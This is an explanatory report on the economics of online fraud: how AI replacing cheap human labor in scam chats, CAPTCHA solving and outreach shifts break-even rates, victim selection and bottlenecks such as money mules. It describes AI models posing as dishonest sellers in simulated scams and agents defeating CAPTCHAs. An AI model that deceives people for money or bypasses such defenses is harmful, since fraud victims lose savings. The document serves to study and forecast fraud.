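# How AI Changes the Economics of Online Fraud When It Replaces Cheap Human Labor

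## Where human labor enters online fraud

Online fraud is the use of the internet to trick people or companies out of money. Common forms include fake investment sites, sham romances, payments for goods that never arrive and advertising clicks that no customer made. Other kinds of online abuse, such as spam and fake accounts, often earn little by themselves but supply what a fraud needs. Abuse economics is the study of online fraud and abuse as a business, with costs, revenues, suppliers and competitors. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) cites estimates that scams and fraud took more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2024.

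Much online fraud depends on human labor. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) starts from the premise that a scam earning a few dollars at a time is worth running only at scale, and that reaching that scale has required paying people to talk to victims. Other people solve website security puzzles, click on advertisements or move stolen money between bank accounts. AI can now do some of this work, and following a fraud from beginning to end helps show which parts.

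### The steps of a fraud

Most frauds against individuals follow the same sequence. The operator gets accounts to work from, contacts people, picks out those who respond, wins their trust, takes their payment and turns it into money that is safe to spend.

One group rarely carries out every step of an online fraud alone. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes an underground economy in which specialists sell each step to one another. In its example, a spammer who sells replica handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a merchant. The merchant pays separate suppliers for internet addresses that disguise bulk sign-ups, workers who solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software), and phone numbers that can receive verification codes. When a Twitter user clicks on the spammer's link, another business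 runs the shop, charges the card and arranges delivery from the manufacturer. The spammer gets a commission, which in this trade is usually 30 to 50% of the sale.

Fraud that depends on a relationship takes more work at each step. In romance-baiting, the clearest case, a scammer builds trust over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of such operations, from coerced chat workers to money launderers. The insiders said that staff first set up dating and social media profiles, often with identities bought for $70 to $100 each.

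The next step is outreach. Operators can buy large sets of contact details, some with personal profiles drawn from social media, and software has sent bulk email for decades. Few people respond. Thomas and colleagues report 3 to 6 clicks per 100,000 messages for email spam and 130 per 100,000 for spam on social networks. In romance-baiting, workers text people and pretend to have reached a wrong number, or start a chat on a dating site.

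The operation then sorts the people who answer. In the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept voicing doubts. It sorted them first because the next step, winning someone's trust, can take a worker weeks or months of daily messages.

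Trust does not always take so long to build. Squire studied a scam in which a seller on a site like Facebook Marketplace offers free furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, which a buyer may pay after a few messages. The older advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum to release a large one that does not exist, falls between these extremes. Thomas and colleagues describe its first messages as automated and the conversation that follows as manual. They cite researchers who answered such scammers with an automated decoy and got replies within one or two days, mostly during Nigerian working hours, which fits people working regular hours.

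Scammers need a believable place for victims to send money. One former worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. The site displays invented profits, and the scammers often let the victim withdraw a small amount early on. The victim then deposits larger amounts, and the scammers demand made-up fees and taxes when the victim tries to withdraw the money. Amerhauser and Thill (2025), in *The Business of Exploitation*, put the average transfer in a romance scam at $4,593 in 2023, compared with $948 in scams that impersonate a company or an official. Victims of romance scams often make several transfers.

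The last step is cash-out, turning a victim's payment into money the criminal can safely spend. Banks and police can freeze or trace a payment, so scam operations hire launderers. Amerhauser and Thill describe intermediaries, called gateway companies, that match a scam operation with a team able to receive money in the victim's country. The team moves the money through the accounts of money mules, people whose bank accounts receive and pass on stolen funds, and usually through cryptocurrency as well. The intermediary and the team each take a fee that depends on the sum, the countries involved and the risk. Some intermediaries also guarantee the operation against lost funds.

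### Three kinds of labor

The human work in online fraud falls into small repetitive tasks, conversation, and skilled work. These differ widely in pay, training, and how easily software can replace the workers.

A person can solve a CAPTCHA in seconds. Solving services send the puzzles to workers in countries such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam, and sell the answers in bulk. The leading sellers that Thomas and colleagues surveyed charged $1 to $2 per thousand. SMS verification creates similar work, because a website texts a one-time code to a phone number and someone has to supply the number and read the code. Click farms sell likes, follows, views and clicks produced by low-paid workers or racks of phones.

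This trade was fairly open. For *Dirty Jobs*, a 2011 study, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected seven years of listings from Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance hiring site. They read a random sample of 2,000 jobs and judged 29% of them to be abuse work. Much of it was filler writing meant to raise websites' search rankings, but buyers also wanted bulk accounts, solved CAPTCHAs and social media followers. *Dirty Jobs* attributes the demand to website defenses. Many of these check for signs of automation, so people hired at very low pay can get past them. Attackers also use freelancers to try out new schemes. Once a scheme becomes popular, workers compete to do it cheaply, and some open their own shops.

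Conversation needs more time, some training and usually a script. Some of this labor is forced. Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, have to run online scams. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries and finds that recruiters deceived most of the workforce about the job or its conditions. In the one division that Gressel and colleagues mapped in detail, 87% of the roughly 300 staff did nothing but make contact and chat. Compounds are the most extreme arrangement, but Amerhauser and Goodwin also found scam centers in Colombian prisons, in rented apartments and inside firms that look like normal call centers.

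Skilled workers build the tools, persuade victims to hand over very large sums, and launder the proceeds. In romance-baiting, senior staff take over the chat when the big investment is near. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this part was too important to delegate because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Technical skill is scarce too, but a few people can supply it to many. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how sellers of hacking tools began running the tools for their customers as a service. Low-waged staff with almost no technical knowledge could then carry out crimes that once needed an expert. According to the paper, "boring" work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out still holds many of these businesses back.

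Researchers disagree about how much of a fraud an outsider can buy. Amerhauser and Goodwin consider the barriers to entry low, since scripts, contact lists, software for tracking victims and even staff are all for sale. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two earlier studies, one of eight anonymous markets and one of a large hacking forum, which found only a limited number of such services. One explanation is that the critical parts of a fraud are hard to outsource. *Entanglement* raises another, that many of the tasks require computing skills but no secrecy, so criminals hire for them on the open market. The Freelancer.com listings support the second explanation, at least for small tasks. Laundering services have probably become more widely available since those studies. Amerhauser and Thill cite reports that a single online marketplace, Huione Guarantee, processed $49 billion in payments from 2021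 on, apparently mostly illicit. The company denied the allegations and called itself a neutral guarantor.

### Costs, conversion and bottlenecks

Suppose a scam operation buys a fake investment site for $200. This is a fixed cost, because the operation pays it once no matter how often it uses the site. The cost per target is $2 if the operation uses the site on 100 people, and 2 cents if it uses it on 10,000.

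Marginal cost is the cost of one more attempt, account or conversation. Suppose a worker earns $500 a month and holds 250 conversations in that time. Each conversation costs $2 in wages. If contact data, accounts and other supplies add 50 cents per conversation, the marginal cost is $2.50.

The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who end up paying. If 10,000 conversations produce 50 payers, the rate is 0.5%. The break-even point is the conversion rate or volume at which revenue equals cost. If each conversation costs $2.50 and each payer sends $1,000, the break-even rate is 0.25%, or one payer in 400, ignoring the small fixed cost.

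Labor share is the fraction of total cost that goes to human work. Here it is $2 of the $2.50 spent on each conversation, or 80%, which is the most that automating the work could save. Even if the labor cost fell to zero, each conversation would still cost 50 cents, and the operation would break even if one conversation in 2,000 led to a payment.

Labor's actual share of costs is harder to estimate. Amerhauser and Thill list rent, electricity, software, bribes and laundering fees among the expenses of scam compounds, along with reported wages of $300 to $700 a month where the compounds pay any. Wages alone understate what an operation could save by replacing its workers, because it would also need no dormitories or recruiters and far fewer guards.

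A bottleneck is the input that limits how much an operation can do once the other inputs are cheap. Suppose the example operation's mule accounts can take 60 payments a month before banks close them. Doubling the conversations to 20,000 would produce 100 people willing to pay, but the operation could collect from only 60 of them. Beyond that point, cheaper conversation would bring in no more money until the operation found more accounts.

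### What AI could change

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and hold conversations. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Software runs the model in a loop, executes its commands and gives it the results. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists steps that agents can take over, including researching targets, writing messages and adapting conversations to the victim. It also lists obstacles that still limit agents, including the need for believable personas, communication delays and access to delivery channels.

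These abilities cover much of the middle of the chain, where the operation contacts people, sorts them and wins their trust, but less of the two ends. A model can fill in a sign-up form, but it does not come with a phone number, identity document or bank account.

When labor gets cheaper, fraud could grow in proportion, grow by less, or change in kind. Proportional growth would make sense if paid conversation had been the main bottleneck and there were plenty of victims and bank accounts. Growth would be slower if operations soon ran short of something else, or if more scammers competed for the same victims. A change in kind could mean long deceptions for sums too small to justify a worker's time, or one person running an operation that used to take a building full of staff.

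Hughes and colleagues call the upper end of this range the "Stand-Alone Complex", a packaged criminal gang that one person can buy and run largely by automation. They call the lower end "Vibercrime", where chatbots help newcomers write code but the business stays much as it was. They looked for both in a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found mostly that existing patterns had intensified. AI adoption was strongest in already heavily automated areas, such as social media bots and search result manipulation, and in some romance scams.

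Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a weakness. Market prices are the most direct evidence of what attackers pay for labor, but advertised prices may not be real. When Motoyama and colleagues posted test jobs on Freelancer.com, they received 228 bids, but only 47 matched market rates. Most of the others were placeholders from bidders who wanted to negotiate in private. Thomas and colleagues found some CAPTCHA sellers charging $20 per thousand and others charging $1, and they warn that many underground shops are themselves scams.

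Records and interviews from inside fraud operations show how the work is divided and who does it, but researchers have uneven access to them. Financial records tend to surface through leaks and police seizures, and criminals who stay off public forums leave few traces there. Most of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed were low-level workers, predominantly trafficking survivors, who could describe the chat work better than the finances.

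Controlled experiments can measure what happens when an AI system replaces the worker. Squire had ten commercial models play a dishonest furniture seller in 1,200 simulated conversations and calculated a cost of about 2.5 cents in model fees per payment. This figure is useful for estimating the cost of the conversations, but not of a whole fraud, because the buyers were also AI models and the experiment left out creating the marketplace accounts and collecting real money.

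Traffic measurements and loss statistics are the closest measures of how much abuse occurs and how much harm it does, but they are also the hardest to interpret. OHCHR cites one estimate that scam operations like those in South-East Asia make $64 billion a year in profit worldwide, and another that values the industry in the Mekong region alone at more than $43.8 billion. Even an exact total would not show what caused a rise, which could be cheaper labor, easier payment by cryptocurrency or more victims reporting their losses.

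## What economic theory predicts when labor costs fall

Cheaper labor lowers the cost of a fraud attempt. The resulting increase in fraud depends on who becomes worth targeting and on what the operation needs besides labor. Simple algebra can separate these effects.

### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the conversion rate, *V* the net takings per victim and *c* the cost per attempt. An attempt pays, on average, when

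*p* × *V* > *c*

Net takings are what the operation keeps after launderers take their fees and banks reverse some of the payments. Dividing both sides by *V* gives the break-even conversion rate, *p\** = *c*/*V*. For the example operation above, with *c* at $2.50 and *V* at $1,000, that was one payer in 400.

Suppose an AI model can do the worker's $2 part of each conversation for 2 cents, while the other supplies still cost 50 cents. The cost per conversation falls to 52 cents, and the break-even rate falls to 0.052%, or about one payer in 1,900. The table applies both costs to five invented groups of targets. It assumes a worker who speaks a second language costs $6 per conversation instead of $2, while the model costs the same in any language.

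| Targets | Conversion rate | Net takings per payer | Expected takings per conversation | Profit with a paid worker | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $4.48 |
| Warier people | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.00 | −$1.50 | $0.48 |
| Poorer people | 0.5% | $150 | $0.75 | −$1.75 | $0.23 |
| Speakers of another language | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5.00 | −$1.50 | $4.48 |
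| Very wary people | 0.02% | $1,000 | $0.20 | −$2.30 | −$0.32 |

Speakers of another language become as profitable as the original targets, because only labor costs had kept scammers from targeting them. Warier and poorer people become slightly profitable. Very wary people remain unprofitable even if the AI model is free, because the scammer's other expenses exceed the money these people yield.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He says the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money, and the gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures. He also argues that the cost is never exactly zero. If it were, attackers would hit every target continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

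Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, where doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks that need effort for each target. Bulk phishing, which uses fake messages to collect passwords, is scalable. He classes spear phishing, which tailors the message to one recipient, as non-scalable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that an AI model can now write such an email for $0.002 to $0.004. The total cost still grows with the number of targets, so the attack is not scalable by Herley's definition, but the distinction matters much less when each email costs a fraction of a cent to write. The estimate does not cover delivering the email or profiting from the response.

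### Why an implausible message can save money

Herley's best-known paper on the subject, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), asks why scammers running an older fraud, the advance-fee scam, tell such an unlikely story. Of the scam emails cataloged on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and a scammer who is making up the story anyway could just as easily claim to write from another country, such as Portugal.

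Herley's answer starts from a difference in cost. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that a person has to conduct. Someone who corresponds for a week and then realizes it is a scam has used up the scammer's labor and paid nothing. Herley calls such people false positives.

In his model, a fraction *d* of the population is viable, meaning that the scammer would make a profit by pursuing them. Each viable person yields a net gain *G*. Each false lead costs *C*. A scammer who pursues everyone expects to make *d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C* per person, which is positive when

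*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the break-even condition in different notation. *G* is what remains after paying for the attempt, so *V* equals *G* + *C*, and the right-hand side is cost divided by takings. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from each viable person must be more than 99 times the cost of a false lead.

Advance-fee fraud falls far short of that. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000 would fall for it, or fewer, so the scammer has to be selective. Let *t* be the share of viable people whom the scammer pursues and *f* the share of everyone else. The expected return per person in the population becomes *d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*, and this is positive when

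*t* / *f* > ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

The left side measures how good the selection is, as the number of times more likely a future payer is than anyone else to end up in a conversation. The right side is the minimum this ratio must reach. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the gain is 100 times the cost, the minimum is about 100. If only one in 100,000 is viable, it rises to about 1,000.

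Scammers cannot observe gullibility, so they need gullible people to identify themselves. In Herley's account, the email does this because people who have seen the story before, search for it online or mention it to a friend do not reply. Herley accepts that a more believable email would bring in more replies and more eventual payers, but argues that it would earn less because the extra false leads would cost more than the extra payers bring in.

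An invented example shows when that is true. Two versions of an email go to the same number of people, and each person who pays sends $1,000.

| | Implausible email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Payers | 10 | 25 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to follow up | $8,000 | −$75,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs 20 cents to follow up | $9,980 | $24,000 |

The plausible email brings in 15 more payers, worth $15,000, and 4,900 more replies. It is the better choice when following up costs less than about $3.06 per reply. As that cost approaches zero, the share of paying repliers needed to break even also approaches zero, so answering everyone becomes profitable.

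Selection also means leaving many potential victims alone. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and a scammer comparing one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the scammer maximizes profit by pursuing about 82% of the viable people. If one in 100 is viable, that share falls to 34%, so the tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24. Better selection would help, but scammers need examples to learn what victims look like, and they have few when victims are rare. Cheaper conversation could ease this problem too, since each failed attempt would cost less.

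Herley inferred the scammers' motive from his model and the wording of their emails, without evidence from scammers. They could have arrived at the same wording by copying whatever had worked before, without calculating the cost of a false lead. The word "gullible" is also open to dispute. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post about the paper, cites a linguistic analysis of these emails by a researcher named Ottenheimer, who said that the victims were primarily well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. That counts against the idea that victims are generally naive. The algebra still holds, though, because it requires only that people who answer an odd email be more likely to pay than people who ignore it.

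### Do chatbots make the implausible message obsolete?

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's explanation to LLMs. They thought the real limit on scams was the labor of persuading people who had already replied, so the many people testing whether ChatGPT could write a better phishing email were missing the main risk. With an LLM, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language. The models' tendency to confidently make things up would help them respond to whatever a target said. Subtler, more flexible scams could also draw on a much larger pool of victims than the people who believe in a Nigerian fortune.

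Herley's model supports the core of this argument. In the example above, a model that handles each reply for a few cents is far below the $3.06 threshold, so the plausible email is the better choice. Cheap conversation also removes a second reason for caution that Herley identified, the risk of going broke. In his example, a scammer with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts has roughly a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the strategy is profitable in the long run. At 2 cents per attempt, the same budget covers 500,000 attempts, with an expected 500 victims.

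The conclusion is less secure if people still do part of the follow-up. Gressel and colleagues found that human operators remained critical in romance-baiting, where senior staff take over before the big investment. Suppose the model handles the early chat for 2 cents per reply, and a person takes over near the end at a cost of $50 per target. If 500 of the 5,000 people who answered the plausible email get that far, paying the human operators uses up all the takings and the scammer loses $100. The implausible email, with 20 of its 100 replies reaching the last stage, earns the scammer $8,998. But if the model drops the doubters early, so that only 100 of the 5,000 reach a person, the plausible email earns $19,900. An LLM therefore has to recognize who will not pay, as well as keep the cost of each chat low.

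The argument also assumes that the operation can collect from everyone it persuades. If its mule accounts can handle only ten payments, the 15 extra payers are worth nothing, and the implausible email is as good as the plausible one.

Scammers did not need LLMs to drop the implausible opening. Romance-baiting starts with an ordinary message, such as a text that seems to have reached a wrong number, and Schneier and Raghavan describe these long scams as the work of people. The workers screen targets during the first few conversations instead of through the opening message. Operations can afford this because victims may send many thousands of dollars and the workers are paid little or nothing. More believable openings are therefore weak evidence of AI use when the sums are large. They would be better evidence in scams that take $50 or $100 from each victim, where operations could never afford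 human follow-up on thousands of false leads.

### How much of the total cost can fall

Set the total cost of an attempt at 1 and let labor be a share *s* of it. Everything else is then 1 − *s*. If labor falls to a fraction *r* of its old price, the new total is

1 − *s* + *s* × *r*

The table works this out for three labor shares.

| Labor share | Total cost if labor falls to 10% of its price | Total cost if labor falls to 1% of its price | Attempts the old budget buys at 1% |
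|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 1.02 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 1.98 times as many |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 9.2 times as many |

If labor is 2% of an operation's costs, even free labor saves only 2%. If it is 50%, the first tenfold cut in the price of labor brings nearly all of the possible saving, and further progress in AI makes little difference. The second tenfold cut matters much only when labor is well over half of the cost. The break-even rate falls by the same factor as the total cost. After both cuts, an operation that needed one payer in 400 to break even would need one in about 408 if labor had been 2% of its costs, and one in about 3,700 if labor had been 90%.

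Bulk email probably belongs near the top of this table, since software already does the sending, and scams built on weeks of chat belong nearer the bottom. It is hard to be more exact. Gressel and colleagues found that about 87% of romance-baiting staff only make contact and chat, but that is a share of the workforce and cannot simply stand in for *s*. Chat workers earn less than senior staff, if they earn anything, and launderers also take a share of the proceeds. But *s* covers more than wages, and Gressel and colleagues report that the syndicates devote major resources to recruiting, training and managing their workforce. They add that replacing staff with software would disperse the operation and make it less exposed to raids, a benefit that wage figures don't include.

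The formula assumes that AI does the job as well as the person did. If it converts only a fraction *q* as many people, the cost per payer is (1 − *s* + *s* × *r*) / *q*. With a labor share of 0.9 and labor at 1% of its old price, an AI that converted only 11% as many people as a human worker would still match the worker's cost per payer. With a labor share of 0.02, a drop of just under 2% in conversions would cancel the saving. Labor-heavy scams can therefore adopt mediocre AI early, provided they have plenty of people to contact. An operation with few good prospects would waste too many of them by using an AI that converts poorly.

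### What keeps fraud from growing in proportion

If the cost per attempt falls by 90%, the number of attempts might rise tenfold or hardly at all. The increase depends on how many people's likelihood of falling for the scam is between the old and new break-even rates, and on whether the operation can get the other inputs it needs.

Cash-out is the clearest bottleneck. Herley argues that recruiting money mules is the limiting factor in stealing bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thief needs a mule to send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. A shortage of mules would explain reports that stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance.

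If AI produced many more victims willing to pay while the supply of mules stayed the same, scam operations would bid against each other for mules. Suppose each victim sends $1,250 and the launderers' cut rises from 20% to 60%. Net takings per victim fall from $1,000 to $500, so the break-even rate doubles. Launderers would then collect much of what the scammers saved on labor. Herley suspects that much of the value in online crime already goes to specialists who sell infrastructure to others.

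Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to fishing in open waters. Phishers draw on a finite pool of money that refills slowly. Each dollar stolen shrinks the pool by at least a dollar, and often by more, because the victim guards whatever is left more carefully. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so they keep arriving until the average phisher earns only what he could have made elsewhere. As total effort increases, the amount that phishers can steal year after year rises to a peak and then falls.

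A simple version of the model illustrates the effect of cheaper labor. Suppose scammers take in an average of $10 per hour when almost none are working, and this average falls by $1 for every 1,000 hours they work in total. More scammers join until the average hour brings in only what it costs.

| Cost of an hour's effort | Total hours | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2,000 | $16,000 |
| $5 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
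| $2 | 8,000 | $16,000 |
| $1 | 9,000 | $9,000 |

As labor costs fall, effort keeps rising, while the total stolen rises and then falls. Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing was already past that peak, partly because a survey estimated that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails, which left few new targets. If so, more automation would mean more phishing but lower total losses. Whoever automated first would profit, but only until others caught up.

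Scams that rely on long conversations are much less clearly past the peak. They have cost far more per target than bulk email, and far fewer people have therefore experienced one. If these scams are still well short of the peak, cheaper AI would at first raise both the number of attempts and the amount stolen. The assumption that anyone can enter the market is also questionable. A guarded compound needs capital, staff and often protection from officials, and these barriers may have kept profits higher than free competition would allow. By lowering the barriers, AI could help newcomers and hurt established operators.

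The 2008 paper also explains why a surge in phishing is poor evidence of profit. Newcomers hear stories of easy money and overestimate their earnings. Others replace those who leave disappointed, and experienced phishers may find it more profitable to sell tools to beginners than to phish. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return, since "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs." He and Florêncio put annual US phishing losses at about $61 million, a fiftieth of one widely reported figure, but warned that their estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. It covers password theft in the 2000s and does not apply to investment scams in which a single victim may lose their life savings.

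As the volume of scams grows, victims and filters learn to recognize them, and the conversion rate falls. An attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide, and Herley notes that it alerts both defenders and rival attackers. If AI cuts the cost per attempt by 80% and greater wariness then cuts the conversion rate by 80%, the scammer earns the original return on each dollar spent but needs five times as many attempts to find each payer. Wariness can greatly reduce payments even when the scammer is an AI. In Squire's simulations, buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid far less often than the others. However, AI may slow the learning, since a model can word every message differently and give filters less repetition to detect.

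Some attacks stay unprofitable even if they look easy in a single case. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users escape harm despite careless habits such as using a dog's name as a password. They answer that knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as a bank password, that software can find the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%, and that the three are independent. The attacker then gets into one account per million people. At $1,000 per account, the attack pays only if each attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* gives $0.002 as the low end for writing one email, which is twice that limit, and rivals using the same trick would reach the same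 accounts.

AI could still change which targets are profitable to attack individually. Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who spends effort on each user must find victims worth far more than average, which requires wealth to be visible and concentrated in few hands. If AI reduces the cost of individual attention to cents, attackers can profit from people of ordinary means who were previously not worth the effort.

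### Predictions that evidence can test

When AI lowers labor costs, the price of fraud services that supply only human effort should fall toward the cost of software that does the same job. The price of products that include something scarce, such as a working phone number or a bank account in someone else's name, should hold steady or rise, because cheaper labor increases demand for the scarce input. If both kinds of price fall together, that input probably wasn't scarce.

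Fraud should grow most where labor makes up a large share of the cost. AI may improve the wording of bulk email, but it should barely change the cost of sending it, so the volume should change little. Scams that depend on conversation should spread to more languages and to poorer targets. Long scams for small sums would be especially strong evidence of this effect, because they could rarely have been profitable with paid workers.

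Fraud attempts should grow faster than payments from victims. As scammers turn to less promising targets and compete for the same people, the conversion rate and average earnings per attempt should both fall. If payments instead rose as fast as attempts, that would suggest that conversation had been the main constraint and that scammers were still far from running out of potential victims. If attempts barely rose despite cheap and capable AI, labor was probably a smaller share of the cost than it appears, or some other input was already limiting fraud.

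Fraud operations should replace chat workers first and keep the people who close large deals and move the money. A compound that kept recruiting chat workers would not fit the simplest version of the theory. AI might convert fewer people than the workers do, or coerced labor might cost the compound's owners so little that they see no reason to replace it.

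## Prices in the market for CAPTCHA answers

CAPTCHA answers are a good test of the theory's prediction that services selling only human effort should fall in price toward the cost of software that does the same job. A solving service sells a few seconds of a person's attention and doesn't have to supply a phone number or bank account. Sellers have advertised their prices openly since the 2000s, and AI researchers now test their models on the same puzzles, so there are figures for both people and software.

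### The human market

The most detailed study of the trade is *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010). The researchers bought answers from eight services over about five months, posed as workers, and interviewed the owner of one service. Each answer has to come back before the website's time limit runs out.

Workers earned about $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007 but only 50 to 75 cents in 2010, when the study was done. At ten seconds per puzzle, a person solves 360 an hour, so the 2010 rate comes to between 18 and 27 cents an hour. Copying distorted letters takes almost no training, so services could recruit wherever wages were lowest. To find out where the workers were, the researchers submitted puzzles in different languages and puzzles that asked for the local time. The replies suggested that they were in China, India and Eastern Europe, among other places.

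Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000 answers. The expensive services may have survived because $20 per 1,000 is only two cents per answer, and a customer who earns much more than that from each account has little reason to look for a lower price. Thomas and colleagues found the same range five years later, with the leading sellers charging $1 to $2. Prices had mostly stopped falling, probably because wages could not fall much further.

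Human solving services answered roughly 80 to 90% of CAPTCHAs correctly on the first try and took from a few seconds to tens of seconds for each, according to earlier measurements summarized in *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

### Why people beat software

Software could already read some CAPTCHAs in 2010, but *Re: CAPTCHAs* argues that paying people to solve them was more economical. If a programmer charged $10,000 for a solver that got 30% of one site's puzzles right, the same money would buy 20 million human answers at 50 cents per 1,000. The solver would need about 65 million attempts to produce 20 million correct answers, which would take about eleven weeks of continuous running at ten attempts per second.

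The site is likely to change its puzzle long before then. A new font or background can make the solver useless, and the attacker has to pay a programmer again, while a human worker just reads the new puzzle. Low accuracy is also a problem, because a site has good reason to block a source that gets seven out of ten answers wrong.

The argument depends heavily on how cheap the labor was. At the 2007 wage of $10 per 1,000 answers, the same solver would have paid for itself after about 3.3 million attempts, or roughly four days at the same speed. The drop in wages meant the solver needed 20 times as many attempts to break even.

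CAPTCHAs kept some value after people began solving them for pay, because buying answers adds a small cost to each act of abuse. *Re: CAPTCHAs* evaluates them on that basis. At $1 per 1,000 answers, one answer costs $0.001. If a spammer earns $0.00001 per message, a figure from the records of a spam campaign, 100 messages cover the cost of the answer.

The price of a CAPTCHA answer matters most when a site has other defenses. An account that sends 1,000 messages before the site closes it brings in one cent, and the answer costs a tenth of that. If the site closes the account after 50 messages, it brings in only half of what the answer cost. A CAPTCHA therefore keeps out schemes that earn almost nothing per account and slightly reduces the profit of the rest. The answer is only part of the cost of a fake account, which may also need a phone number.

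### What general AI models cost

The $10,000 solver could handle only one kind of puzzle. A multimodal model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, can attempt a puzzle it has never seen by reading the instructions on the page. The attacker no longer has to pay for a new solver whenever a site changes its puzzle, so most of the fixed cost disappears, and the attacker no longer needs 65 million attempts to recover it. But each attempt costs more, because the company that runs the model charges for it.

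So far, AI solvers have cost much more than human labor. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) compares several of them, including Halligan, a 2025 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Halligan solved 60.7% of puzzles from 26 families, took a median of 21.8 seconds and cost $24 per 1,000. If that price includes failed attempts, correct answers cost about $40 per 1,000. Oedipus, another 2025 system, was built for puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. It solved 63.5%, took more than 100 seconds each time and cost $30 to $130 per 1,000.

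To see how the cost depends on the puzzle, Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types, using ordinary commercial access and no special training. On eleven of the types, the models averaged more than 40% accuracy on the first try. These mostly involve recognizing something, such as picking out the animal in a grid of pictures. If each try is independent, 40% accuracy means an average of two and a half attempts per success and a 78% chance of passing within three tries.

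The models averaged less than 20% on six other types, which require clicking an exact point, clicking icons in the right order or adding up dice. GPT-5 often described the right answer but then clicked in the wrong place. In one case, it correctly explained how to follow a path to its end but clicked more than 700 pixels away.

GPT-5 solved the easy CAPTCHA types for less than 10 cents per success, while the hard ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. Giving the model a memory of its earlier failures helped very little. Across the six hard types and three similar ones from other sources, its average chance of passing within three tries was 24.4% with memory, compared with an estimated 21.0% without it.

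Wang and colleagues describe the cost of solving the easy puzzles with GPT-5 as similar to that of human solvers. They assume that people charge 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, or $5 to $20 per 1,000, but leading sellers charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 in 2015. GPT-5 costs up to 10 cents per answer on the easy types, which is 50 to 100 times the 2015 price. A buyer who cared only about cost would have had little reason to switch from people to GPT-5.

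The newest solver in the comparison avoids these fees because its models are small enough to run on the operator's own computer. Salman and Bicakci combined a fast image classifier with a slower general model and tested the solver on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, a widely used puzzle that asks visitors to select pictures containing, for example, a bus. The solver passed all 100 sessions. It got 87.9% of the individual puzzles right on the first attempt, with a median time of 17.1 seconds per puzzle and 35.2 seconds per session. A demonstration page is a fairly easy test, however, because a busy site may respond very differently after many sign-ups from the same source.

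| Date | Solver | Cost per 1,000 | Right on first try | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Human services | $1–20 | About 80–90% | Seconds to tens of seconds |
| 2015 | Leading human services | $1–2 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | Halligan | $24 | 60.7% | 21.8 seconds |
| 2025 | Oedipus | $30–130 | 63.5% | Over 100 seconds |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 on easy types (Wang and colleagues) | Under $100 | Mostly above 40% | Tens of seconds |
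| December 2025 | GPT-5 on hard types (Wang and colleagues) | 10 to 100 times the easy types | 0–30% | Similar or longer |
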